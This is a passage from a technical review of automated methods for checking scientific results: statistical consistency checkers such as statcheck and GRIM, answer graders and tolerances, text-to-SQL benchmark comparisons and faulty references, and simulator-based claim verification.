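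A program can check table totals with the invariants described earlier, such as the rule that group sizes add up to the number of patients. Each percentage should also equal its count divided by its group size. The tolerance has to allow for rounding, since three equal shares, each rounded to 33.3%, add up to 99.9%.

A validation study of statcheck contained an error of this kind. One column of its results listed 47 correct flags, 5 false flags, 632 results correctly left unflagged and 5 missed errors. These add up to 689, but the study had only 685 results. Pleunes (2025) recalculated the percentages in a bachelor's thesis, *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, and found that the number of false flags should be 1. He contacted the researchers, and the table now has the correct figure.

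### Errors in published papers

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. It found readable results in 16,695 of them. Of those, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% had at least one gross inconsistency. Among individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% grossly so. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). This could reflect a bias towards significant findings, but the comparison also depends on how many p-values of each kind were close to .05.

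Impossible means seem to be common too. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM Test*, examined 260 psychology articles and could test 71. Of these, 36 had at least one inconsistent mean and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received nine sets, and confirmed at least one reporting error in each of those nine articles. But in one case they had also flagged correct means, because they overlooked that the scores were averages over several questions.

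Researchers disagree about how reliable statcheck is. *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (Nuijten, 2018) reports an accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9%, based on a comparison with hand-checked results from 48 articles. High accuracy is easy to reach here because most p-values are right. The hand-checkers found inconsistencies in only 34 of the 685 results that statcheck could read, so a program that never flagged anything would have been 95% accurate.

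With default settings, statcheck flagged all 34 inconsistent results and 26 others. Whether 18 of those 26 were false flags depends on what counts as an error. Seven were for "p = .000", which is never exactly true, and eleven were for results where the paper applied a statistical correction but printed the uncorrected degrees of freedom. The remaining eight were one-sided tests. Turning on the search for one-sided tests removed seven of these eight false flags but also made statcheck miss five real errors.

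Corrections for multiple testing can also cause false flags. A researcher who runs three tests may multiply each p-value by three to reduce the risk of a chance finding, so a correct .01 becomes .03 and no longer matches its test statistic. Pleunes reports that corrections accounted for 97 of 798 inconsistencies (12%) in a separate sample of articles that used various corrections.

The larger problem is that statcheck missed 435 of the 1,120 hand-checked results (39%), mostly because they were in tables or not in exact APA format. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (Böschen, 2024) cites an earlier reanalysis by Schmidt that put statcheck's sensitivity, the share of real errors it catches, at 52%. The validation study put it at 85% to 100%. Schmidt's figure is probably lower because it counts errors in results statcheck couldn't read.

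Böschen also showed that a semicolon instead of a comma, or an extra space, makes statcheck skip a result, and that the program mistakes some other statistics for chi-square tests. Many of his test strings are artificial, and he develops a competing extraction tool, but the formatting problems are real. Because statcheck leaves unread results out of its output, a report without flags may mean that the paper has no errors or that the program checked very little. Listing unread results as inconclusive would distinguish these cases.

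False flags do less harm when authors can answer them before others see them. PsychOpen (2017), a publisher of psychology journals, has run statcheck on every accepted research article since the start of 2017 and asks authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication. By contrast, statcheck reports on about 50,000 papers drew objections when they appeared on PubPeer, a public site for comments on published research (R-bloggers, *Statcheck*).

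### Language models that extract the numbers

A language model can extract statistics written in almost any format, and a program can then do the arithmetic. Pleunes used GPT-4o-mini to extract the statistics from 40 articles and a Python script to recompute the p-values. The system found 805 of the 869 results recorded by hand (93%). He argues that 51 of the 64 missed results should not have been recorded, mostly because they had no p-value. Removing them would raise the detection rate to 98%. The comparison with statcheck is not entirely fair, because he excluded eight articles whose results were in tables missing from the files.

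He built a similar system for GRIM with the larger GPT-4o, and it performed much worse. The table compares its GRIM flags with means that Brown and Heathers had marked as inconsistent, and the p-value flags with the hand-checked results. The last column also counts formatting errors such as "p = .000" as real errors.

| Check | Flags | Confirmed | False flags | False flags, stricter definition of error |
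|---|---|---|---|---|
| statcheck, default settings | 60 | 34 | 43% | 13% |
| statcheck with search for one-sided tests | 48 | 29 | 40% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini and recomputed p-values | 64 | 53 | 17% | 6% |
| GPT-4o and GRIM | 117 | 20 | 83% | not applicable |

The GRIM system often applied the test to means of data that weren't whole numbers. It also missed 41 of the 61 inconsistent means, many of them in tables. A p-value usually appears beside its test statistic, while a mean, its sample size and the type of data may be paragraphs apart. The 83% is approximate because Brown and Heathers did not mark every error. Newer models would probably extract the numbers better, but a wrong sample size would still produce a convincing but wrong verdict.

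Other tools combine several checks. Scienceverse's *metacheck* (2026) includes statcheck and makes language models optional. Its developers want error rates published for every automated check. Feldman (2026) advises users of *effectcheck*, another consistency checker, to verify its results independently.

Some systems leave the whole search for errors to a language model. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran a model-based checker on 2,500 published machine-learning papers, looking for problems such as wrong calculations in tables. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 83.2%, so about one in six was a false alarm. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single model call would have caught more than half of 29 known errors in equations and proofs, and the full tool nearly all of them. That test used only papers with known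 errors and measured whether the tool found them, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on papers containing 145 verified errors. Working from the text alone, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims and p-value errors, and Qwen2.5-VL found 28%. Explicitly asking the models to verify the papers raised their overall detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. Both models are older, so current ones may do better.

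### Consistency and truth

A paper can pass all these checks and still be wrong. For example, the means, interval and p-value in the delivery report would agree with one another because they all came from the same incomplete data. The checks also cannot show whether a paper used the right test.

These checks are also weak against deliberate fabrication. Someone who types invented numbers into a table may well create an impossible mean, but someone who invents a whole dataset and analyses it with ordinary software gets consistent statistics. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) makes a similar point about language models that can generate entire papers, including the tables, a capability the designers of GRIM and statcheck did not anticipate.

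A reported number can be real but attributed to the wrong source. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the numbers without proper support existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. If an agent copies a mean, an interval and a p-value from the same wrong run, they will still be consistent with one another, so recomputing them won't reveal the error. Searching the files for the number doesn't help much either, since that test accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

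Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also tests whether the text around a number identifies the right source. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%). But it certified only 23% of the claims it evaluated, and the annotators could trace most of the rest too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore treat uncertified claims as cases for human review, not as errors.

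## Checking numbers, tables and query results against an answer

Consistency checks need only the paper. Sometimes a judge also has a reference answer, such as a number that an expert computed in advance, and can compare the report with it directly. However, programs that make this comparison often reject correct answers because of formatting, and the reference answer can also be wrong.

### Four layers of checks

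Suppose a judge asks for the trial's results in JSON, a text format that lets a program look up each value by name. A program can then check the file in four layers, from simplest to most demanding.

| Layer | Example | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The file is valid JSON | An answer that stops halfway | An empty but valid file |
| Schema | The size of the drug group is present and is a whole number | A missing field, or "about 190" | A group of −191 patients |
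| Constraints | The group sizes add up to the total | 191 + 221 = 421 | 222 + 221 = 443, which includes the 31 excluded patients |
| Reference | The fall in blood pressure matches 6.2 mmHg | A value outside the tolerance | The right value from a wrong method, or an error in the reference |

A schema lists the fields that a file must contain and the type of each. Checking a file against it catches few substantive errors because a wrong value usually has the right type. In the survey data that Nixon and colleagues used, one model coded some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1, which this check would miss because both are whole numbers.

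Constraints are based on knowledge of the data. A range check might require blood pressure to be between 60 and 260 mmHg, which catches 1300 typed for 130. Besides the key-uniqueness check described earlier, a program can test whether each patient's clinic code exists in the list of clinics. Range checks can also reject correct data because a few patients have extreme readings, so a person should review any value outside the range.

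A checker may fail to parse a file whose results are all correct, for example because the agent put a sentence of explanation before the JSON. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, describes a rule for avoiding such false rejects. An agent that solves the problem and follows the instructions must receive full marks, so the checker has to compare numbers as numbers and ignore order where order has no meaning. If it still rejects a correct answer, the developers fix the instructions first and the format handling second, without making the problem easier. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), a system for checking scientific answers, has a separate label for answers that are cut off, repetitive or refusals, so they aren't confused with wrong ones.

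### When two values count as equal

The crudest way to compare two answers is as text. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, point out that the default scorer of DSGym, a collection of data-science benchmarks, treats "0.2" and "0.20" as different. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite an audit of widely used programs for checking maths answers. The audit rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, and four configurations of the programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Two configurations of the same software disagreed on half. (Comparing formulas properly takes computer algebra, which has its own section.)

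Numbers need the same unit before a program can compare them, so 61% has to become 0.61. The program also needs a tolerance. It typically accepts an answer a for a reference r if

|a − r| ≤ max(A, R × |r|)

where A is the absolute tolerance, a fixed amount, and R is the relative tolerance, a share of the reference. Relative tolerance adapts to the size of the number, but it shrinks to nothing near zero, which is why checkers add a small absolute tolerance. Zheng and Hsu's strict grader uses a relative tolerance of 2%, which works for many measurements but not for every number:

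| Reference | Accepted at 2% | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 412 patients | 404 to 420 | A count should match exactly |
| The year 2019 | 1979 to 2059 | A date 40 years out passes |
| p = 0.012 | 0.01176 to 0.01224 | Rejects 0.0124, which rounds to 0.012 |

The audit that Gupta and Joshi cite found a related fault in one checker, which accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A relative tolerance of 0.01% would have this effect.

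It is safer to choose a separate tolerance for each kind of value. Counts, years and identifiers should match exactly. A rounded number can differ by up to half a unit in its last digit, so a reference of 0.012 allows anything from 0.0115 to 0.0125. For results that depend on random numbers, the tolerance should come from the spread between runs.

With tables, the program also has to decide whether row order and duplicates matter. In the shop's data, the correct answer to "Which orders went out in several parcels?" is orders 101 and 103. Three common rules treat other outputs differently:

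| Output | Same rows in the same order | Same rows in any order | Same rows, ignoring order and duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103, 101 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 101, 101, 101, 103, 103 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The loosest rule suits this question, but it would pass a ranking in the wrong order, and it misses duplicate rows like those that inflated the shop's revenue. It is the default rule of BIRD, a popular benchmark for questions about databases (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025, *SpotIt*). The strictest rule fails correct answers when the question doesn't ask for an order. A checker that applies one rule to every question will therefore be wrong on some of them.

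### Finding the answer in a long output

A grading program has to find the answer in an output before it can compare it with the correct one. Zheng and Hsu tested how well graders do this on outputs from LAMBDA, a data-analysis agent, for 153 questions that each had a single number as the answer. LAMBDA writes code, runs it and comments on the results, so an output can contain dozens of numbers. A human reviewer read every transcript and judged 72 answers correct and 81 wrong.

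The simplest grader took the last number in the output. An improved version split the output into blocks and chose the one that shared the most words with the question, with a bonus for phrases such as "the answer is". It then compared the reference with the closest number in that block. If this grader rejected an answer, a lenient grader used GPT-4o-mini to read the whole output, extract the intended answer and compare it with the reference, with a tolerance of 3%. If an output had no clear answer, or more than three candidates, the system asked LAMBDA for a single number, up to twice.

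| Grader | Correct answers accepted (of 72) | Recall | Wrong answers accepted (of 81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number in the output | 19 | 26% | 0 |
| Keyword-anchored extraction | 62 | 86% | 0 |
| Lenient model grader | 70 | 97% | 0 |
| Keyword-anchored, no follow-up requests | 17 | 24% | 0 |
| Lenient, no follow-up requests | 25 | 35% | 0 |

LAMBDA's true accuracy was 47%, but the simplest grader, which takes the last number in a response, would have put it at 12%. LAMBDA usually ends with numbered suggestions for next steps, so the last number was often a step number. Keyword-anchored extraction also made mistakes. When one question asked what share of borrowers had a mortgage or owned their home, LAMBDA correctly answered 0.61. The keyword-anchored grader picked up the 2 from a line of code that rounded the result to two decimal places, while the lenient grader found the 0.61.

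The follow-up requests mattered as much as the choice of grader. LAMBDA needed them on 98 tasks, and on 94 of those it then gave an answer that a program could grade. The requests mostly changed how LAMBDA presented its answer. In one task it had computed the right rate, 4.4, but surrounded it with other numbers, and after a second request it replied with only "4.4".

No grader accepted an answer that the reviewer had judged wrong, but with 70 accepted answers, that is still compatible with a long-run error rate of about 4% among accepted answers. The result is also less informative because the reviewer used the same references and 3% tolerance as the lenient grader, so the two could disagree only about which number was the answer. The only reviewer saw the automatic grades while screening short excerpts, which may have influenced the labels, and nobody measured how often a second reviewer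 would have agreed. The study also covers a single agent and dataset, and the agent and the lenient grader both ran on OpenAI models.

Even a perfect comparison can show only that an answer differs from the reference, not whether the answer is wrong. One question asked for the p-value of the hypothesis that higher-quality drone blades pass inspection 3% more often than standard ones. LAMBDA answered 0.006 and the reference was 0.012, so every grader correctly reported a mismatch. LAMBDA had run a one-sided test, while the reference came from a two-sided test, which gave exactly twice the p-value. Zheng and Hsu call this an analytical error but also say the answer is statistically defensible. Because the hypothesis specifies a direction, rejecting the answer may be unfair. A program could also compare the answer with half the reference, much as statcheck allows for one-sided tests, but someone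 would have to anticipate every such alternative.

### Comparing query results

Text-to-SQL systems translate a question about data into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Benchmarks usually run the system's query and a human-written reference query on one test database, and accept the system's query if the results match.

Different queries can return the same result by accident, as with the earlier query that did not exclude trial accounts. According to *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025), this is more likely when data is sparse, because many wrong queries return nothing and two empty results match.

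Testing on several databases helps, but the gain depends on how rare the revealing rows are. Suppose the question asks which customers spent more than £100, and a wrong query also includes those who spent exactly £100. A tester creates databases of 20 customers, each with a random whole number of pounds from 1 to 200. The chance that one database reveals the error is

1 − (199/200)²⁰ ≈ 10%

With ten databases, the chance of revealing the error rises to 63%, and with a hundred the error is almost certain to show. But if the amounts are in pence, a hundred databases reveal it only about 10% of the time. One database with a customer who spent exactly £100 would be enough to reveal it.

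*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports adding such rows by hand for 6 questions in a random sample of 100 from BIRD. One question asked for the slowest lap in a motor race, and the database stored lap times as text. An 11-minute lap ranks below a 2-minute lap when sorted as text, because "1" comes before "2". The existing data didn't expose this mistake, so the researchers added a lap of 11:00.365.

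Klopfenstein and colleagues automated the search for databases on which two queries return different results. Their tool treats each table as a few rows of unknown values and expresses the result of each query as a logical formula. It then uses a solver to find values that make the two results differ. For a query that selects numbers above 1 and another that selects numbers above 2, a table containing only the number 2 is enough. The tool runs both queries on the database it found to confirm that the results differ.

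They applied this to queries from ten text-to-SQL systems that had passed BIRD's test, allowing up to five rows per table. The systems' measured accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and the top system dropped to third. Finding a database that exposed a difference took less than four seconds on average. Most differences appeared with only two rows per table, the limit that *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) uses in training. To limit computation, that training runs the search only when the results on the test database already match.

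The search leaves some queries unchecked, because it doesn't support every SQL feature and can run out of time. Klopfenstein and colleagues count those queries as correct. On the harder Spider 2.0 benchmark, 46 of the queries by the system OmniSQL passed the ordinary test. The published percentages imply that the tool could analyse 28 of them, and it found differences in 16. The other 30 count as correct, including the 18 it couldn't analyse, which this report classes as inconclusive.

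*SeQLean* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to try to prove that two queries give the same result on every database with a given structure. It doesn't need a reference query because it can compare several queries that a language model wrote for the same question, but the model may misread the question in the same way each time. The proof can also include constraints on the data. Without them, a method may reject a correct query because of a database that could never exist, such as one where parcels arrive before they are sent.

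### Wrong reference answers

A stricter comparison makes a judge more accurate only if the reference is right. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the 207 queries from one system that their search had rejected. The system's query was wrong in 26% of these cases, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference query was wrong in the other 64%. At that rate, perhaps only 54 of the 207 rejected queries were really wrong.

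In one example, the task was to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query should have excluded two codes for normal results, but a syntax mistake made it exclude only one. On BIRD's database, the mistake didn't change the result, and the generated query returned the same date of birth.

Jin and colleagues measured how common such errors are. An AI agent examined each question and reference query by running its own queries on the database. Human experts then reviewed every problem it reported and looked for similar errors elsewhere. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples from a subset of BIRD (52.8%) and in 76 of 121 from a version of Spider 2.0 (62.8%). The true rates could be higher, since the experts did not fully review the examples in which the agent found no problems.

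These figures count ambiguous questions and wrong background information as well as wrong queries. Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of the 100 BIRD questions in their random sample, and 41 of these needed a new reference query. One reference query counted kindergarten pupils in a question about grades 1 to 12. Another, from Spider 2.0, swapped latitude and longitude and so searched for weather data in the wrong place.

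Jin and colleagues then re-evaluated 16 text-to-SQL systems on the corrected sample. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. On average, the corrections changed 16 of a system's 100 answers from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. Some of these changes occurred because they had reworded 19 of the questions. But in 12 cases CHESS went from wrong to right when only the reference query changed, and 11 of its 12 queries matched the new reference.

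### Mistakes that the reference and the grader share

A system that makes the same mistake as the reference gets credit for a wrong answer. Jin and colleagues found that several BIRD references counted the same item more than once because the annotators had forgotten the SQL keyword DISTINCT. The system SFT CodeS-15B made the same omission on two of these questions, so its answers were marked correct until the references were changed.

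A grader that repeats the reference's mistake rejects every correct answer. *K2-Horizon* calls this a concordant bug. Its automated system uses a coding agent to turn problems from research papers and question-and-answer sites into training tasks, each with a reference solution and a program to grade answers. The agent produced 9,220 tasks and tested each with four attempts by an open model. All four attempts can fail because a task is usefully hard or because the task itself is faulty. The most common cause of these false failures was a mistake that the reference and the grader shared.

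Suppose a drug's concentration in the blood halves every 6 hours, and a task asks when it will reach 10% of its starting level. The answer is 6 × log₂(10) ≈ 19.9 hours. If the task's author uses the natural logarithm by mistake, the reference solution gives 13.8 hours. If the grader uses the same formula, the reference solution passes and an agent that answers 19.9 fails. Running the reference solution through the grader, which is the usual test, will not reveal the error.

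The remedy in *K2-Horizon* is to keep the code that derives the reference separate from the code in the grader, and to add an independent check that substitutes the expected answer back into the original problem. After 13.8 hours, the concentration is

(1/2)^(13.8/6) ≈ 0.20

or 20% of the starting level, not 10%. Substitution works well here because it goes from the answer to the problem and doesn't need the formula that caused the mistake. It helps less when the answer is a statistic. The deviations from a mean must add up to zero, so a program can substitute a reported mean back into the data. But they also add up to zero if the author averaged the wrong patients.

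A grader also needs testing on answers other than the reference. The *K2-Horizon* system submits empty, wrong, malformed, truncated and partly correct answers, and none may earn credit. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use engineering software, adds valid alternative solutions. Its graders accepted all 85 alternatives and, after repairs, all 96 reference solutions in a sample. Task authors labelled the test submissions before the grader ran, and a second person reviewed the labels without relying on the grader's output, a precaution that Zheng and Hsu's study lacked. But the flawed submissions were empty or reported results without the required files, so the test doesn't show whether the graders would catch a plausible wrong design.

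When every system disagrees with the reference, either side may be wrong. In the BIRD test, all ten systems passed the ordinary check on 36 questions but differed from the reference under the stricter search. Klopfenstein and colleagues found a faulty reference in 31 of these cases, an ambiguous question in 3 and a real error by the systems in only 2. But in one *K2-Horizon* task about materials, all four attempts divided by 1,000 in a unit conversion instead of multiplying. The *K2-Horizon* developers therefore accept a task as hard only after substituting the expected answer back into the problem.

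## Simulators and scientific calculators

Substituting an answer back into the problem works for the drug-concentration task because one formula describes the whole process. Many scientific claims are about a process that no single formula describes, but a program can imitate such a process. A simulator takes a description of a situation, such as a circuit or a flu outbreak, and computes what happens. A scientific calculator applies a fixed formula, for example to calculate a molecule's mass from its atoms.

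Models often judge scientific results badly without such tools. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a 2023 system that gave a language model access to chemistry tools. Its developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell the system's correct results from its flawed ones. Simulators also make errors, and a checker cannot pass or fail a claim without an estimate of how large those errors are.

### From a claim to a verdict

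Suppose a clinic's emergency plan states that the vaccine fridge will stay below 8°C during a 4-hour power cut. The checker has a simulator of the fridge, which the clinic has compared with thermometer readings from several trial power cuts.

The checker first translates the claim into inputs for the simulator, which needs the length of the power cut, the starting temperature, the room temperature and the time constant, a measure of how slowly the fridge warms. The claim supplies only the length of the power cut, 4 hours. A temperature log gives a starting temperature of 4°C, the plan assumes a room at 25°C, and the trials gave a time constant of 24 hours. If the checker has to guess any input, it should record the guess, because the verdict may depend on it.

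Next, the checker confirms that the case lies within the simulator's validity range, the conditions under which someone has compared its output with reality and found the error acceptable. Here, the trials covered a full fridge with the door shut, in rooms between 15°C and 30°C. The simulator would also return a number for a half-empty fridge, but nobody knows how wrong it would be.

The simulator then computes the temperature after t hours:

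T(t) = R − (R − T₀) × e^(−t/τ)

where R is the room temperature, T₀ the starting temperature and τ the time constant. After 4 hours the result is 25 − 21 × e^(−4/24) ≈ 7.2°C.

Most simulators have no exact solution like this and advance in small time steps, which adds a numerical error. A convergence test repeats the run with progressively smaller steps. A simple solver that treats the rate of warming as constant within each step gives 7.50°C with one 4-hour step, 7.35°C with 2-hour steps, 7.29°C with 1-hour steps and 7.26°C with half-hour steps. Each halving of the step changes the answer by about half as much as the previous halving, so the values are converging. If they changed erratically instead, the verdict would have to be inconclusive.

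A sensitivity test changes the inputs instead. A room 1°C warmer raises the final temperature by only 0.15°C, but a fridge that starts 1°C warmer raises it by 0.85°C. If the clinic had no log and the fridge might have started at 5°C, the simulated temperature could be as high as 8.1°C, and the claim could not pass the check.

*Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) applies the same test to a simulator's assumptions. For example, an epidemic simulator may predict that closing schools lowers the peak of infections because children infect each other less, because people travel less, or because of an assumption about who meets whom. The paper's system, MechSim, first fits uncertain parameters to observed data by approximate Bayesian computation, which tries many values and keeps those whose output resembles the data. It then changes one parameter or assumption at a time, reruns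 the simulator and measures how much the outcome changes.

Finally, the checker compares the result with the claim, allowing for the simulator's own error. For example, if the fridge simulator was within 0.5°C of the thermometer in every trial, the checker would allow for an error of up to 0.5°C.

| Claim: the fridge stays below 8°C | Simulated temperature | Range with simulator error | Verdict |
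|---|---|---|---|
| For 4 hours | 7.2°C | 6.7 to 7.7°C | Pass |
| For 5 hours | 7.9°C | 7.4 to 8.4°C | Inconclusive |
| For 8 hours | 10.0°C | 9.5 to 10.5°C | Fail |
| For 4 hours, half empty | Outside the validity range | Unknown | Inconclusive |

A program that compared 7.9 with 8 directly would pass the 5-hour claim, although the fridge might well be too warm by then.

Claims that state a value need a slightly different rule. Suppose a claim gives the value a and has to be right to within t, and the simulator returns s with an error of at most e. The check should then return

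- pass if |a − s| + e ≤ t
- fail if |a − s| − e > t
- inconclusive otherwise.

If the plan gives 7.0°C after 4 hours and must be accurate to within 1°C, it passes, because 0.2 + 0.5 is less than 1. If it must be accurate to within 0.3°C, the result is inconclusive. Under this rule, a simulator whose error is larger than the required accuracy can never be used to pass a claim, but it can still be used to reject claims that are far off.

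### How much each kind of oracle can settle

| Oracle | Examples | What a pass can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculator | Molecular mass, unit conversion, clinical scores | The author applied the formula correctly |
| Physics solver | Quantum chemistry, circuits, fluid flow | The claim follows from the equations and the approximations in the solver |
| Approximate score | Docking, protein structure prediction | The candidate is worth a better test |
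| Learned surrogate | A neural network that imitates a simulator or predicts experiments | The claim fits the patterns in the training data |

A calculator can apply a formula exactly and still return an estimate. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates how fast a patient's kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine. For a 60-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has 1.0 mg/dL of creatinine in his blood, it gives (140 − 60) × 72 / (72 × 1.0) = 80 mL per minute. A program can confirm the 80, but the patient's real clearance may differ. Chemistry software often returns both exact results and estimates. RDKit, a popular library, calculates a molecule's mass from its atoms and estimates how the molecule would divide between oil and water. A checker needs to distinguish the functions that return estimates from those that don't.

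Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much running the tools helps in *Sci-PRM*. They asked an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to judge steps in which an AI system had used tools on questions about molecules and proteins. The model was right 51% of the time from reading alone and 86% when it could also run the code. But the average time per step rose from 0.7 to 283 seconds, mostly because of slow outside services such as BLAST, which searches databases for similar protein sequences.

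Physics solvers use approximations, so two sound calculations of the same quantity can disagree. Of the 61 computational-chemistry systems that Dral and colleagues surveyed, 15 compute free energies, which help to show whether a reaction will proceed. Nine of the 15 use a fast method that treats a molecule's vibrations as ideal springs, and the other six sample many arrangements of the atoms. Engineering solvers also approximate. A circuit simulator is nearly exact for a few resistors, but its results for circuits with transistors depend on the model used for each transistor. Most industrial fluid codes approximate turbulence instead of resolving every eddy.

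In one published use, a system called AICC carried out the calculations that referees had requested for five *Nature Communications* papers, and two language models compared its reports with the authors' own calculations. One preferred AICC's reports and the other the authors' calculations. Dral and colleagues recommend grading separately whether the procedure was valid, whether the calculation ran correctly, and whether the conclusions follow from it.

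Docking programs predict how a small molecule fits into a protein and score the fit. A good score is a reason to test the molecule but doesn't show that it binds, and a poor score isn't strong evidence against binding, because proteins can change shape. Structure predictors also give confidence scores, but high confidence in a protein's overall shape doesn't establish what a single mutation would do. If a judge has only these scores, it should return "inconclusive" for most claims about binding or function, though the scores can help in deciding what to test next.

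Learned surrogates are fast, but their errors are hard to predict from outside. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation* (Fawkes, Hodgson and Hartford, 2026) studies models that predict how switching off one gene changes the activity of the others. It reports that, until recently, such models often did worse than always predicting the average effect of all the training experiments.

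They tried a very simple alternative, which averages the measured effects of switching off related genes:

predicted activity = normal activity + average change for the related genes

The idea is that genes often work in groups, so disabling one gene in a group has similar effects to disabling another. The simple average beat nearly every model in the comparison, including GEARS, a well-known neural network.

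To find out how accurate a prediction could be, they split the cells from each experiment in half and used one half to predict the other. For 60% of genes, the simple average came very close to this limit. The genes it predicted badly tended to have weaker effects. A checker that uses such a predictor might therefore return "inconclusive" when the predicted effect is small, even if the predictor is accurate on average.

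### SimulRAG: checking the uncertain claims

SimulRAG, the system by Xu and colleagues mentioned earlier, uses simulators to check and correct long answers to scientific questions. A typical question gives the emissions in a climate scenario and asks how much a city will warm. The system works as follows:

1. A language model writes five answers to the question without using the simulator.
2. The model splits each answer into its 8 to 12 most important claims and merges duplicates.
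3. Each claim gets a confidence score, which is higher if more of the five answers support it.
4. GPT-4o reads the simulator's handbook and decides whether the simulator could check the claim.
5. The system selects claims that have a confidence below 0.4 and that the simulator can check.
6. A language model translates the question into simulator settings, and a program runs the simulator and turns the output into text.
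7. A model compares each selected claim with that text and keeps it, corrects it or marks it as undecided.
8. The system drops claims whose confidence is still below 0.4 and writes the final answer from the rest.

The simulators cover climate, flu and city traffic. Two of them are learned surrogates of larger simulators, because simulators such as the full climate models take too much computation to run for every question. Before each run, a program rejects settings that are not valid JSON, have the wrong names or fall outside the permitted range, and the model tries again. In 600 test calls, the model retried 30 times, 23 of them because of wrong names.

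Xu and colleagues tested SimulRAG on 1,000 questions about climate, 1,000 about flu and 200 about traffic, with GPT-4o and Claude models. They compared it with methods that gave the model the simulator's output before it answered or had it revise a finished answer. On average, SimulRAG's answers contained 30.4% more distinct true claims than those of the strongest alternative, and the proportion of claims that were true was 16.3% higher.

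They also compared ways of choosing which claims to check. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-4o when the system checks 45% of the claims.

| How the system chooses claims | Climate | Flu | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Least confident first | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Least confident that the simulator can check | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Choosing the least confident claims to check barely helped on the traffic questions. On the flu questions, skipping claims the simulator could not check helped more than choosing the least confident ones. The filter for uncheckable claims removed 34.5% of the climate claims, 41% of the flu claims and 50.4% of the traffic claims. Checking the remaining 55% of claims would have raised the F1 score by only 2.2 points on average, so checking selectively can save many runs when a simulator needs a lot of compute.

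Under the selection rule, a mistake that appears in all five answers gets a high confidence score and never reaches the simulator. The system also drops uncertain claims that the simulator can't check, even if they are true. That is reasonable for writing a cautious answer, but a judge should keep such claims and mark them inconclusive.

The larger problem is that SimulRAG prompts the model to assume that the simulator's output is completely accurate, and the reference answers came from the same simulators. The improvement in accuracy is therefore mostly better agreement with the simulator. One question is whether the city of Chaiwu would warm modestly (less than 1.0°C) or significantly (1.0°C or more). The simulator gives 1.08°C, so the reference answer is "significant". If the simulator's error for a single city could exceed 0.08°C, the right verdict is inconclusive.

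### rbio1: a fallible model as the source of rewards

A surrogate can also supply rewards for training. Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, in *rbio1*, trained a small language model to predict the results of gene experiments, such as whether partly switching off one gene in liver-cancer cells changes the activity of another. Laboratory experiments are too slow and expensive to check every answer, so rbio1 learned from three kinds of reward:

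- If someone had already done the experiment, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0.
- Otherwise, a biological model could supply the reward, which was the probability it gave to the answer.
- A third kind of reward depended on how well the reasoning matched known facts about the genes in a public database, the Gene Ontology.

Each answer could also earn rewards for following the required format and mentioning the right genes. The reward from each checker counted double so that these other rewards would not outweigh it.

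A graded reward should make uncertain predictions count for less, but the training method partly undoes this. It takes a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are "yes" and half "no", and their other rewards are all the same. If the biological model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. If the probability is 0.99, they are 0.99 and 0.01. Both pairs become +1 and −1, so the language model gets the same push towards "yes". The difference in certainty matters only when other rewards also vary within the group.

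Istrate and colleagues tested this on PerturbQA, a benchmark with data from four human cell types. They trained a small neural network on experiments with three of the types and used its predictions for the fourth as rewards. The resulting language model did about as well on the fourth type as versions trained on experimental data, judged by F1 and a similar balanced measure. It found more of the real effects and correctly rejected about as many non-effects. It also beat GEARS and the untrained language model.

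Combining checkers could improve the results, depending on the order. Training first on Gene Ontology facts made the model find more real effects but also raise more false alarms. Training on experimental data afterwards corrected this, while the reverse order made the results worse.

The language model can also inherit the biological model's mistakes. Biohub's *Reasoning with cells* acknowledges that this kind of training risks producing an inaccurate model, and cites comparisons in which the trained model outperformed several baseline language models. VentureBeat also reports that a version trained on which genes are active together could predict the effects of switching genes off, a different task. But a model can beat those baselines and still repeat the biological model's errors. A more direct test would use only questions on which the biological model and the experiment disagree, and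 check which of the two the language model's answers match.

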